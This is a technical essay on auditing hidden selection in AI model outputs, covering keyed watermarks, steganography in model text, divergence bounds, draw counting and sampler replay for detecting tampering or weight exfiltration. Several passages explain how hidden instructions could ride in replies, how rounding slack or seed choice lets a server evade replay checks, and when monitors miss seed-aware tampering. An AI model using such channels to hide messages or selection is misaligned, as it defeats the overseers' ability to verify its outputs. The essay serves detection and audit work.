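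If the selector uses the design with $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ and picks a new random key for every output, the outputs are independent and each has exactly the base distribution $Q$. Even a test with unlimited computing power then has zero advantage in distinguishing a thousand outputs from a thousand draws from $Q$. Someone with the list of keys could still confirm one bit of selection in every output.

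Steganography can do the same with real text. In the one-bit scheme of Hopper and colleagues, a truly random function serves as an endless supply of fresh keys, so the letters have exactly the ordinary distribution. Yan and Murawaki's claim of zero KL divergence likewise depends on each offset being truly random.

This kind of secrecy requires a lot of key. When $\bar P=Q$, the identity gives $I(K;X)=\mathbb{E}_k\,D(P_k\,\|\,Q)$, so an output with $b$ bits of selection carries $b$ bits of information about its key. For a thousand outputs with 8 bits of selection each, the keys together need at least 8,000 bits. Hopper and colleagues list the need for arbitrarily long shared secrets among the drawbacks of earlier information-theoretic work on steganography.

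Selection with a fresh key also probably shouldn't be called selection if nobody keeps the keys. An ordinary sampler turns random numbers into text. If we call those random numbers the key, the key determines the whole reply, and the divergence for a fixed key equals the reply's entropy. A 1,000-token reply with 2 bits of entropy per token would count as 2,000 bits of selection, even though the program only sampled from the base. A large divergence for a known key therefore doesn't show that an optimizer has changed anything an outsider could care about.

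The useful quantity is how far the joint distribution of everything the auditor receives, averaged over everything the auditor doesn't know, diverges from the base distribution. This divergence can be zero when each output uses a fresh key, but it eventually becomes positive when a short key is used for many outputs.

### One key for many outputs

Suppose a selector uses one random key of $\lambda$ bits for $m$ outputs, and that under a known key each output adds $b$ bits of selection. For a known key, the divergence of the whole batch is $mb$ bits. Write $\bar P_m$ for the distribution of the batch averaged over keys, and $Q^m$ for $m$ independent draws from the base. The same identity, applied to the batch, gives

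$$D(\bar P_m\,\|\,Q^m)=mb-I(K;X_1,\dots,X_m)\ge mb-\lambda,$$

because no number of outputs can reveal more than $\lambda$ bits about a $\lambda$-bit key.

Take $\lambda=128$ and $b=8$. At $m=16$ the total selection is 128 bits and the lower bound on the distance from the base is zero. At $m=1{,}000$ the total is 8,000 bits, so the distance is at least 7,872 bits. The key can hide at most 128 bits of selection, however many outputs there are.

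The bound is exact in the simplest cases. If a one-bit key chooses between $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ and is reused, all $m$ outputs come from the same pair. Two outputs from the base come from the same pair only half the time, so two outputs are 1 bit from the base, three are 2 bits, and $m$ are $m-1$ bits. The distance of zero at $m=16$ is also achievable, because a selector could use the first 8 bits of its key for the first output, the next 8 for the second, and so on, until the sixteenth output uses the last of the key.

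A selector that doesn't keep track of its position in this way, and applies the same rule to every output independently, loses perfect secrecy at the second output. For two outputs to look exactly like base draws, the averages over keys of $P_k(x)$ and $P_k(x)^2$ must equal $Q(x)$ and $Q(x)^2$ for every $x$. Then $P_k(x)$ has zero variance across keys, so $P_k=Q$ for every key and the selector leaves the base distribution unchanged. The distance from base draws may still be tiny at first. If a rule looks random and the texts are long and varied, two outputs reveal almost nothing unless they are identical.

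A large KL divergence doesn't always mean that a test can succeed with high probability, because rare outputs can contribute most of it. Here, though, an unlimited test can simply search for the key. Suppose each key accepts a set of outputs with base probability $2^{-8}$, and the test asks whether any key accepts the whole batch. For selected outputs the answer is always yes. For base outputs, a given key accepts all $m$ with probability $2^{-8m}$, so the chance that any of the $2^{128}$ keys does so is at most

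$$2^{128}\cdot 2^{-8m}=2^{-(8m-128)}.$$

With 17 outputs, the chance of a false alarm is at most $2^{-8}$, so the advantage is at least 0.996. With 1,000 outputs, that chance is at most $2^{-7872}$.

Selection with a reused key is therefore always *statistically* detectable over many outputs. After about $\lambda/b$ outputs, a test with unlimited computation can detect it. The selection can stay hidden only if detecting it takes too long. A search through $2^{128}$ keys does take too long, and a secure pseudorandom function ensures that no efficient method does noticeably better.

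Sixteen training samples can in principle determine all 128 bits of the key, and a discriminator that stored the key in its weights could recognize each later output. But training would have to extract the key efficiently, which the security of the pseudorandom function rules out. Estimating thousands of bits of divergence from a limited sample is a separate difficulty.

### Where the proofs become computational

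The bound also accounts for the earlier examples. For the generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits, the seed acts as the key. Fixing the seed leaves only one possible output, which gives a divergence of 256 bits. Subtracting the seed's 128 bits leaves 128 bits, the distance already calculated. That distance is present from the first output, even though every output has a fresh seed. The single-pass watermark of Christ and colleagues has about 1,870 bits of selection in a 1,000-token response, so with a 128-bit key the response is at least 1,742 bits from the base on average over keys. The rejection-sampling watermark has 10 bits of selection per response, so its bound becomes positive at the thirteenth response.

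For the same reason, security proofs for steganography, like those for the watermarks, treat true randomness and its pseudorandom replacement separately. Pang and Bai go from their real scheme to ordinary sampling in three steps. The first replaces pseudorandom numbers with truly random ones, which changes the distribution in a way that no efficient test can detect. The other two steps don't change it at all. All of the divergence from the base therefore comes from using a short key in place of a long supply of random numbers.

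The hidden message can serve as part of the secret if it is random and the warden doesn't know it, because he then has to average over messages as well as keys. Yan and Murawaki tested a version of their scheme on GPT-2 with no key and no random offsets, and with random 128-bit messages the average divergence was only about $10^{-14}$ bits per token. This protection is lost if the warden chooses the message, as he does in the definition of Hopper and colleagues. With the full scheme and a known message of 8,192 bits, the key alone determines the text, which has about 8,192 bits of empirical entropy. If the key has 128 bits, the average over keys is at least about 8,064 bits from the base.

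Hopper and colleagues use a similar gap to prove that secure steganography requires one-way functions. They use a $k$-bit key to hide a random message of $k^2$ bits. Anyone with the key can compute the message from the stego text, so someone who has only the stego text is uncertain about only about $k$ bits of the message's information. An ordinary cover text is unrelated to the message, so it leaves all $k^2$ bits uncertain. For $k=128$, that is 128 bits compared with 16,384. If the scheme is secure, no efficient test can distinguish the message paired with its stego text from the message paired with an unrelated cover text.

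If stego texts and cover texts have almost the same entropy, the first pair has much less entropy than the second but looks the same to efficient tests, so it has false entropy. If stego texts and cover texts differ noticeably in entropy, the texts alone provide the false entropy. Håstad and colleagues proved that any efficient program whose output has false entropy can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. So if ordinary communication can be sampled, secure steganography in this sense exists exactly when one-way functions do.

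In public-key steganography, the sender uses only the receiver's public key, which the warden also has. According to *Public-Key Steganography*, such schemes cannot be information-theoretically secure, so their security can only be computational. A warden with unlimited computing power can search for a private key that matches the public one and then decode letters as the receiver does. If he asks the sender to hide a random 20-bit message, a stego text will decode to that message, while an ordinary letter will do so only about one time in a million. He and the sender have the same information, so there is no secret key for him to average over, and the bound on the distance is the full $mb$ bits starting with the first letter.

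## The case that a change no efficient test can see leaves everything measurable intact

A watermarking program with a 128-bit key can move a model's outputs thousands of bits from the base distribution without any efficient test detecting the change. Cryptographers treat two distributions as interchangeable when no efficient test can tell them apart. Any efficient measurement of quality or harm could itself serve as such a test, so the watermark cannot have noticeably changed its results.

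### Equal for practical purposes

Goldreich, in *Computational Randomness*, a survey from 1987 or 1988, called this view behavioristic because it treats two objects as equal if they show the same "feasibly measurable" behavior. He contrasted it with an older approach, which measures a string's randomness by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By that measure, a 256-bit output of a generator with a 128-bit seed is very different from a random string because a much shorter program produces it, though the two are the same to an observer who can't find that program.

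Suppose we replace an efficient program's random bits with the output of a pseudorandom generator. If the program's results changed noticeably, it would be an efficient test for telling that output from true randomness, and by definition no such test exists. Goldreich adds the unprovable thesis that every practical purpose corresponds to some polynomial-time procedure. If he is right, the generator's output is as good as true randomness for every practical purpose. The same reasoning applies to encryption. A sender can hide a message by adding a random key of the same length. If the key is a generator's output instead, an eavesdropper can't efficiently compute anything from the encrypted text that he couldn't have computed without it.

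Watermark designers draw the same conclusion about model outputs. Christ and colleagues write that an undetectable watermark can't lower the quality of text, since the drop would reveal it. Zhao and colleagues extend this to every quality metric that an efficient program can compute, including metrics computed over many outputs together. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) tested the prediction on images in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. They used a pseudorandom code to choose the random numbers from which Stable Diffusion 2.1 starts each image, and found no loss of quality, while every earlier scheme they tried lowered it. Their watermark could carry up to 2,500 bits per image when nobody tried to remove it, so the hidden change doesn't have to be small.

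### From a score to a discriminator

Let $s$ be an efficient program that gives each output a score between 0 and 1, and suppose the average score is higher under $P$ than under $Q$ by $\varepsilon$. To build a discriminator, draw a cutoff $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and label an output $x$ "selected" if $s(x)>t$. This happens with probability exactly $s(x)$, so the discriminator's advantage is

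$$\mathbb{E}_P[s]-\mathbb{E}_Q[s]=\varepsilon.$$

If the average score falls instead, swapping the two labels gives the same advantage. The discriminator takes barely longer to run than $s$. Therefore, if every efficient discriminator has advantage at most $\varepsilon$, the average of any efficient score changes by at most $\varepsilon$.

For example, if an automated judge rates base replies at 0.62 on average and optimized replies at 0.70, a test that checks whether the judge's score exceeds a random cutoff between 0 and 1 has an advantage of 0.08 in telling them apart. Some fixed cutoff does at least as well, because 0.08 is the average advantage over all cutoffs.

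A small advantage limits the change in a score's average only if the score is bounded. Suppose selection adds one reply in a million with a reward of a billion, and other rewards are near zero. The average reward rises by about 1,000, but the best advantage on one reply is only about one in a million. If the best advantage is $\varepsilon$, the average of a score with range width $R$ can change by at most $R\varepsilon$. Even when the reward is unbounded, the share of replies above any cutoff can't change by more than $\varepsilon$, because each reply counts as 0 or 1.

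The same argument works for a score that depends on a batch of outputs, such as how varied a hundred replies are. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a watermark that makes an image model produce only excellent pictures of dogs. A judge who sees one picture at a time may find nothing wrong, but anyone who looks at twenty will notice that they all show dogs. An undetectable watermark can't have this flaw, because undetectability covers tests on many outputs as well as tests on one.

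Computer code is a realistic test case because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. *MarkMyWords* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) compared watermarks on a set of programming problems. Llama 3's answers passed 17.5 percent of the tests without a watermark, 11 percent with a green-token watermark, and 11.5 percent with a scheme that derived its random numbers from only the last three tokens. Running the tests and labeling failures "watermarked" therefore gives an advantage of about 0.06 against either scheme. Watermarked answers passed as many tests as unmarked ones only under schemes that keep the model's distribution and use a long enough fixed list of random numbers.

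An auditor who finds a large advantage can conclude that the outputs changed, but not that they got worse. On stories, book reports and news articles, the green-token scheme kept quality within 1 percent of the original, as judged by a language model, although an observer with enough text could have detected the watermark. Piet and colleagues conclude that indistinguishability isn't crucial for watermarks on ordinary prose.

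A quality metric can reveal a watermark that its designers meant to be undetectable. *Luminark* (2026) presents a rival image watermark and compares it with the pseudorandom-code scheme on nine models, using a metric that compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. The pseudorandom-code images scored clearly worse than unmarked images, while Luminark's scored close to them. If the gap is real, the metric is an efficient test that detects the mark from 50,000 images, and the scheme wasn't undetectable as implemented. But the comparison comes from a competitor, used one fixed watermark per experiment, and conflicts with what Gunn and colleagues found on their own model, so it's weak evidence against the scheme.

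### Why best-of-n can't hide

The argument applies directly to best-of-$n$, because best-of-$n$ is meant to raise a score. If rewards never tie, the density ratio $nu^{n-1}$ rises with an output's reward percentile $u$, so the best possible test is a cutoff on the reward. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not do better by using other features of the text.

For $n=16$ the best cutoff is at percentile $16^{-1/15}\approx 0.831$ and gives the advantage of 0.78 calculated earlier. If half the outputs are selected, the test classifies a single output correctly about 89 percent of the time.

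A tester who doesn't know where the cutoff lies can draw one fresh reply from the base model for the same prompt and label the given output "selected" if its reward is higher. A best-of-16 output has the higher reward with probability 16/17, or 94 percent, because the comparison involves seventeen base draws, sixteen for the selector and one for the tester, and each is equally likely to be the best. Ties can only lower this figure, as Beirami and colleagues point out. A base output has the higher reward half the time, so the advantage is $16/17-1/2\approx 0.44$. This is the random-cutoff discriminator again, with the percentile as the score, because the percentile of a fresh draw is uniform between 0 and 1. With a hundred draws instead of one, the tester could place the cutoff near the 83rd percentile and get an advantage close to 0.78.

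A reward that is ordinary for a simple question could be in the top 1 percent for a hard one, so a tester who compares raw rewards across prompts will usually do worse than one who can sample the base model on each prompt.

Other ways of optimizing for a reward are no harder to detect. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) places best-of-$n$ in a wider class of methods that multiply each output's base probability by a non-decreasing function of its reward. The class includes the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims for under a standard model of preferences, where the multiplier is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ for reward $r$ and a constant $\beta$. For every method in the class, the best test is a cutoff on the reward. Real training only approximates that target, but an output's reward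 can still be compared with that of a fresh draw from the base model. If a trained model's replies beat the base model's 70 percent of the time on some computable reward, this comparison has an advantage of 0.2, however the model was trained.

If an optimizer raises a bounded score that the tester can compute, the tester therefore gains an advantage at least as large as the rise. Hidden selection can take about as many draws as useful selection but have a very different effect on reward. The rejection-sampling watermark with $b=10$ takes about 1,025 draws per reply and puts the outputs 10 bits from the base for a known key. Best-of-1,024 takes 1,024 draws and puts its outputs about 8.6 bits from the base. Its outputs beat a fresh base reply 99.9 percent of the time, while the watermarked outputs win half the time on any computable reward, up to a negligible difference.

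An optimizer might select outputs using a reward model that the tester doesn't have. If that model measures something like helpfulness, the tester's own measure of helpfulness will probably rise too, but by less. If its scores look random to everyone else, as the outputs of a pseudorandom function do, the tester's measures stay the same and selection raises only the optimizer's secret score.

### Readers who know the secret

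Marked text's agreement with a secret key can matter to someone who knows the key. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that quality is unchanged only if its definition doesn't depend on the key. For example, a score for whether $F_k$ maps a text to zeros is far higher on marked text, but the proof doesn't cover this score because no test can compute it without the key.

A program that has the key could read a hidden message in the model's replies and act on it. Capacity measurements for steganography suggest that an 800-token answer can carry about 540 hidden bits, enough for a short instruction. The harm happens in the program that reads the message, and to everyone else the answer is as harmless as any other.

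Someone who holds the second view can reply that the auditor left out part of the system. If he feeds base texts and selected texts to the reading program and records what it does, the key inside that program becomes part of his test. He doesn't have to extract the key or even know it exists. If the program acts differently on the two kinds of text, he will see the difference.

This reply is convincing when the auditor knows who will read the outputs and can run those readers, but he can't do that when outputs go to the public. He could have another model rewrite every text before release to try to destroy any hidden message. Piet and colleagues found that paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed the two best watermarks they tested at least 60 percent of the time. That isn't dependable, and those watermarks weren't designed to carry instructions. If a secret reader is a serious possibility, the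 auditor learns very little about what the outputs can do from a discriminator's failure to tell them apart from base outputs.

### Properties that cost too much to check

Goldreich illustrates how randomness depends on the observer with a game in which Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses the result while it is in the air. The coin's motion already determines the answer, but Bob can't measure it well enough and is right half the time. Good instruments don't help if he can't process their readings before the coin lands, but he might do much better if they feed a powerful computer.

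An auditor may be in Bob's position when someone else has more computing power. Suppose a service gives its users random 256-bit encryption keys, and somebody replaces them with the outputs of a generator that has a 60-bit seed. Suppose also that the only way to recognize such a key is to try seeds. An auditor who knows the generator and can make $2^{50}$ tries per key finds the right seed for about one key in a thousand, so his advantage is about 0.001. An attacker who can make a thousand times as many tries finds the seed almost every time and can read every user's messages. The replacement surely matters in practice, even though the auditor's best feasible test can barely tell a generated key from a random one.

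The defender replies that these keys aren't computationally indistinguishable from random ones in any meaningful sense, because a feasible search can find a 60-bit seed. The mistake was to define "efficient" by the auditor's budget. With a 128-bit seed, neither the auditor nor the attacker would find anything. More generally, a property can affect people only through a process that runs in a reasonable time, and a test could in principle run that process too.

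I think that's right as a reading of the definition, but it moves the difficulty to the budget.

A result about tests with at most $T$ gates covers only properties that a circuit of about $T$ gates can check, and some properties take longer to check than any auditor has. For example, whether medical advice leaves patients healthier ten years later is measurable, but nobody can measure it before releasing the model.

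### Tests nobody has found yet

The proof assumes that no efficient test can distinguish the optimized outputs from the base distribution. An auditor usually knows only that the tests already run detected no difference. Goldreich warned that a sequence that passes some statistical tests may still fail a new one, and so may be unfit for a use that nobody has tried.

The pseudorandom-code watermark for images is a recent example. Gunn and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell marked images from unmarked ones, and it failed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, then found efficient ways to detect codewords from the same family of codes. The fastest takes about four million operations.

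One of their attacks recovers some of the secret parity checks from the public encoding key. It splits each check into two halves, lists the possible halves, and looks for pairs that cancel. For the image scheme, this takes fewer than $2^{46}$ operations at every setting the designers considered.

Another attack exploits the program that generates the keys. The public key is a table with one row for each position in the codeword. Once the attacker removes a mask, which is also public, any two positions with identical rows carry equal bits, except where noise has flipped one of them. In one setting for text, the codeword has 131,072 positions, and the program fills 99 percent of the rows by adding together a few rows from the other 1 percent. If each parity check covers four positions, there are about 375 million possible sums for about 130,000 rows, so about 22 pairs of rows should match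 by chance. If noise flips one bit in ten, the bits in each pair agree 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a random string. Over 100 codewords, the 22 pairs would agree about 1,804 times out of 2,200, compared with about 1,100 times in random strings, where chance typically shifts the count by only about 23.

The attacks need the public key, whereas the classifier had only images, so the attacks don't prove that the mark can be detected from images alone. Wang and colleagues also propose larger parameters and a better way to generate keys. But these codes were supposed to look random even to someone with the encoding key. An auditor who had that key and relied on the classifier would have missed a test that any laptop can run.

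A defender can point out that the pictures look as good as they did before anyone found the attack, and that nobody cares whether hidden sets of bits add up to an even number. An auditor can measure harm or quality directly, and those results remain valid whether or not some other test exists.

Direct measurement is better evidence about any property the auditor has thought of. The general guarantee was attractive because it also covered properties he hasn't thought of, but a classifier's failure to distinguish optimized outputs from base outputs doesn't provide that guarantee. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that experiments on watermark quality can miss a whole class of prompts on which the outputs are poor.

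### Rare harms

Even a correct bound on the advantage can allow a rare harm to become much more common. Suppose an auditor establishes that no test of any kind has an advantage above 0.01. A harm with base probability $10^{-6}$ can then have probability up to $10^{-6}+0.01$, which is about ten thousand times as high.

A selector can actually reach this limit. Let it return an ordinary base output 99 percent of the time and a harmful one, drawn from the base model's own harmful outputs, the remaining 1 percent. The probability of harm becomes

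$$0.99\cdot 10^{-6}+0.01\approx 0.010001,$$

and the total variation distance from the base is just under 0.01. A service that sends a million replies a day would go from about one harmful reply a day to about ten thousand.

To use a general discriminator to rule out even a doubling of this harm, the auditor would have to show that its advantage is below one in a million. For a discriminator that labels about half of all outputs "selected", the measured advantage typically differs from the true one by $0.7/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of test outputs of each kind. Reducing that error to one in a million takes about 500 billion outputs of each kind.

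The defender has two good replies. First, cryptographic indistinguishability requires every efficient test to have a negligible advantage, and 0.01 is not negligible. If the best advantage is $2^{-64}$, the harm's probability can rise by at most about $5\times10^{-20}$, which is too little to matter. Second, an auditor who can recognize the harm should count it instead of training a general discriminator. A thousand outputs from the selector above contain about ten harmful ones, while a thousand base outputs almost certainly contain none. Even a harm detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs would flag about 199 of 10,000 selected outputs and 100 of 10,000 base outputs, a difference far larger than chance would produce.

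Counting works only for harms that the auditor can recognize and that occur on the prompts he tests. If the selector returns harmful outputs only for one unusual prompt, he won't find them by testing ordinary prompts. For harms he can't count, a bound on the advantage limits only the absolute increase in probability, whereas a cap on the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ limits the factor by which the probability of any harm can grow, however rare it was initially.

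## The case for bounding selection from the sampling process instead of the outputs

An auditor can bound the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ by counting how many outputs the selector drew for each one it returned. A discriminator that a secret rule can fool can't provide this bound. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) similarly control risk through the models' output probabilities, because some risks can't be detected in the outputs.

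### A cap on any choice among n draws

Suppose a program draws $X_1,\dots,X_n$ independently from the base distribution $Q$ and returns one of them. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, call the way it chooses a *selection rule* and let the rule depend on the draws in any way. The rule may use a reward model, a secret key or unlimited computing power.

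Let $S$ be any set of outputs. The returned output can be in $S$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is in $S$, so

$$P(S)\le 1-(1-Q(S))^n\le n\,Q(S).$$

Selection makes no event more than $n$ times as likely, so $P(x)\le nQ(x)$ for every output $x$. The log of the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ is therefore at most $\ln n$, and so is its average under $P$, which is the KL divergence.

The proof assumes nothing about the selection rule, so the cap holds for every fixed key, as long as the draws don't depend on the key. Someone can therefore rely on the cap without being able to recognize a selected output or knowing what the rule selects for.

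The divergence has a slightly tighter limit of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which best-of-$n$ reaches when scores never tie. In that case, best-of-$n$ raises the probability of the top fraction $q$ of outputs to exactly $1-(1-q)^n$, for every $q$, and no other rule for choosing among $n$ draws can give a fraction $q$ of outputs a higher probability. An unlimited test therefore separates selected from base outputs at least as well under best-of-$n$ as under any other such rule, so no other rule can produce a larger divergence. For a secret rule that chooses among sixteen replies, the limit is 2.65 bits per reply.

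If a harm has a base rate of one in a million, then with $n=16$ its rate after selection is at most 16 in a million. A selector can nearly reach this limit by returning a harmful reply whenever one of the sixteen is harmful. A service that sends a million replies a day would average at most sixteen harmful replies a day, up from about one.

An auditor who knows $n$ shouldn't replace it with a KL divergence. If he knew only that the divergence was at most 1.84 nats, the value for best-of-16, the same harm could occur about one time in six.

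### When the number of draws varies

Many selectors keep drawing until they find something they like. Let $N$ be the number of draws, which is now random. The program returns one of its draws, so the probability that it returns something in $S$ is at most the expected number of draws that land in $S$:

$$P(S)\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{X_i\in S\}\Big]=\sum_{i\ge1}\Pr[N\ge i]\,Q(S)=\mathbb{E}[N]\,Q(S).$$

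The middle step is valid because whether the program makes draw $i$ does not depend on that draw's value. The cap is therefore the expected number of draws.

A keyed rejection sampler meets this cap exactly. With $b$ bits of selection, it needs $2^b$ draws on average and makes each output it can return $2^b$ times as likely. The version by Christ and colleagues, which does not alter low-entropy replies, averages 1,025 calls for $b=10$, just above the true maximum ratio of 1,024.

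Counting draws also detects the earlier selector that returns a harmful output 1 percent of the time, which would pass an advantage bound of 0.01. If the harm has a base rate of one in a million and the program finds harmful outputs by drawing, it makes $0.99\cdot1+0.01\cdot10^6\approx10{,}001$ draws per reply on average. The rate of harm increases by the same factor.

Drawing many samples isn't by itself evidence of selection, because a program could draw a thousand replies and return one at random, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

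Estimating the expected count from records takes care, because a few very long searches can dominate it. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 randomly chosen requests and finds that none used more than 16 draws. He can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests exceed 16. In the worst case, all of those return something harmful, which adds 300 harmful replies per million to the 16 that the cap allows. He would need about three million records to bring that 300 down to one. A sampling program that always stops by the sixteenth draw removes this problem.

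The number of draws also needs a limit for each prompt. A selector limited only to an average of sixteen draws per prompt could make one draw for most prompts and use the rest on those where the base model is most likely to produce something harmful.

Block and Polyanskiy show that the number of draws from the base needed to imitate a target distribution can grow exponentially with the target's KL divergence from the base. If no output is more than $M$ times as likely under the target, rejection sampling with $n$ draws fails with probability at most $e^{-n/M}$. For $M=1{,}024$, 5,000 draws reduce the failure rate to under 1 percent, but for $M=2^{40}$, or 40 bits of selection, a similar failure rate would take trillions of draws. They also show that a small total variation distance between the target and the base does not by itself limit the number of draws needed.

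### Selecting tokens, and selecting many outputs

The cap is much weaker if the program selects while it generates the text. Suppose it draws $n$ candidates for each token and keeps one. Given the text so far, each token is at most $n$ times as likely as it would be without selection. These factors multiply, so a text of $T$ tokens can become up to $n^T$ times as likely.

The table compares three ways of choosing between two candidates in a 500-token reply. Each generates 1,000 tokens in total.

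| What the program chooses between | Number of choices | Cap on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Whole replies | 1 | 2 |
| Passages of 100 tokens | 5 | $2^5=32$ |
| Single tokens | 500 | $2^{500}\approx3\times10^{150}$ |

The increase in the last row is only an upper limit, but much smaller increases can matter. For example, if the base model produces each token of a 20-token harmful text with probability one half, it produces the whole text with probability of about one in a million. A program that draws two candidates for each token and keeps the one that continues the harmful text produces the whole text with probability $(3/4)^{20}\approx0.003$. That is about 3,300 times the base rate, whereas choosing between two whole texts would only double it.

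If a program chooses each of $m$ replies from $n$ draws, selection can also make a particular combination up to $n^m$ times as likely. Suppose the base model recommends a certain product in a tenth of its replies. Ten independent replies all recommend it with probability one in ten billion. Best-of-16 selection can raise the probability for each reply to $1-0.9^{16}\approx0.81$, and the probability that all ten recommend it to about 13 percent.

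Harms in single replies are easier to bound, because their expected number over $m$ replies is at most $mnQ(S)$. The factor stays at $n$ however many replies the service sends. The auditor therefore has to decide, before choosing $n$, whether he is worried about individual replies or about patterns across them.

### Measuring a change in the weights

Counting draws doesn't help when someone has changed the model itself. An auditor who can run both the original and the new model can instead estimate the divergence from their probabilities. He samples $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from the new model and computes

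$$\widehat D=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\ln P(x_i)-\ln Q(x_i)\big].$$

Each log-probability is a sum over tokens. If the new model gives a reply a log-probability of $-180$ nats and the original gives it $-192$, that reply contributes 12 nats to the average. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 nats, averaging over 10,000 replies gives a standard error of 0.1 nats. This estimate doesn't depend on whether a classifier can learn to tell the two models' replies apart.

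For best-of-$n$, the model's probabilities don't directly give $P(x)$. Beirami and colleagues propose estimates that use the base probability $\varepsilon$ of the chosen output. The simplest is

$$\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon},$$

whose average is at least the true divergence. When $n\varepsilon$ is small, it is too high by about $(n-1)/n$ nats, and they give a second estimator to close this gap. The simple estimate is in fact valid for any selection rule, because its numerator is the probability that at least one of the $n$ draws equals $x$.

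Log-probabilities can't detect the single-pass watermark of Christ and colleagues, however, because it changes only the sampler's random numbers. The reported token probabilities stay the same, so the log-probability estimate is zero, however large the divergence is for a fixed key. Counting draws also fails, because the program runs the model only once. The cap assumed that draws follow $Q$ even when the key is known, but here the key determines them.

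The auditor therefore has to check the random numbers as well.

### Replaying the sampler

Many systems choose tokens by the *Gumbel-max* method. The model gives each possible token $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$, and the sampler outputs the token with the largest value of

$$\ell_i+T g_i,$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and the $g_i$ are random numbers from a fixed distribution. A program computes these numbers from a short seed. Anyone with the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling code and the seed can work out which token should have come next.

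*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the reply again, and recomputes the sampler's choice at each position. If the provider's token is different, the verifier records how far that token's total fell below the recomputed token's total, up to some maximum. The verifier then averages these gaps over many tokens.

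Gaps occur even when nobody cheats. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which running a model 1,000 times on the same prompt, with no sampling randomness, produced 80 different replies. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input matched token for token.

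To decide how large a gap is normal, Karvonen and colleagues ran correctly configured models on different graphics processors and with the work split up in different ways. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. They then introduced deliberate errors and measured how many tokens a classifier needed to recognize them:

- A wrong seed, or weights compressed to 4 bits, usually took 100 to 500 tokens.
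- A small loss of precision in the model's stored intermediate results took roughly 1,000 to 5,000.
- On one model, tested across mixed hardware, the averaged gap couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. A different way of combining the gaps worked better.

The wrong-seed result is the most relevant to hidden selection. A sampler with the wrong seed still draws from the correct distribution, so a discriminator can't detect it from the text alone. The replay detects it within a page or so of text. A sampler that takes its random numbers from a secret keyed function should be just as easy to detect, since its choices would match the declared seed only by chance.

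Karvonen and colleagues also compared the replay with a test that needs no seed, which measures how unlikely the text is under the trusted model. A provider with a compressed model could adjust the temperature so that its text was, on average, as unlikely as the original model's. The test without the seed then did little better than guessing, while the replay still worked.

Some verification methods check only the model's internal calculations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a provider could pass these checks with any text by running it through the correct model afterwards and reporting the resulting calculations. These methods confirm that the model could have processed the text, but not that the sampler produced it.

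### What numerical noise leaves open

A replay has to accept mismatches that rounding could have caused, and a selector can use this tolerance. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freedom this leaves a compromised server that leaks data through its choice of words. It counts the tokens that the check would accept at each position, because that number limits how much information the choice can carry. For a model with 30 billion parameters, it reports that replay reduced the information that could leak to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be.

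In a simplified version of their analysis, rounding leaves about 2 percent of tokens undetermined, with two acceptable values each. A 1,000-token reply then has about 20 such tokens and $2^{20}$, or about a million, acceptable versions. If each version on its own roughly follows the base distribution, choosing among them is like choosing among a million draws. A cap of about a million gives no protection against a harm with a base rate of one in a million. A 100-token reply has about two undetermined tokens, so its cap is 4.

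These are worst-case figures, since a selector would have to search the versions for the right one, and each change affects the text that follows. But Rinberg and colleagues warn that some prompts may leave more positions open than the average.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed replies from four models and found that between 0.40 and 1.75 percent of tokens mismatched even without tampering. Between 41 and 87 percent of replies contained at least one mismatch, so rejecting every such reply would be useless. Their monitor instead accumulates evidence across replies, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. When the tampering program couldn't see the seed, the monitor caught it after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. When the program knew the seed and deviated only slightly,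 the monitor often raised no alarm within 250 replies. An auditor should therefore keep the seed away from any program that could use it to select outputs.

### Who chooses the seed

A perfect replay shows that the reply follows from the declared seed, but every token would also match if the provider had tried a thousand seeds and declared the one whose reply it preferred. This is ordinary selection among a thousand draws, so the cap is 1,000 if the auditor knows how many seeds the provider tried. If the auditor doesn't know, and the provider may choose any 32-bit seed, the only cap the auditor can rely on is about four billion.

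The seed must therefore come from a source that the provider can't control, after the provider has fixed everything else. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents such a procedure for audits of private datasets. The data holder first registers a commitment to every item. The sample then depends on a random value that didn't exist when the holder made the commitment, taken from a public network that emits a new one every few seconds. Independent servers check a name agreed in advance, which stops the holder from starting over after an unwelcome result. The same order of steps would work for a model's seeds, with the prompt and the model version in place of the dataset.

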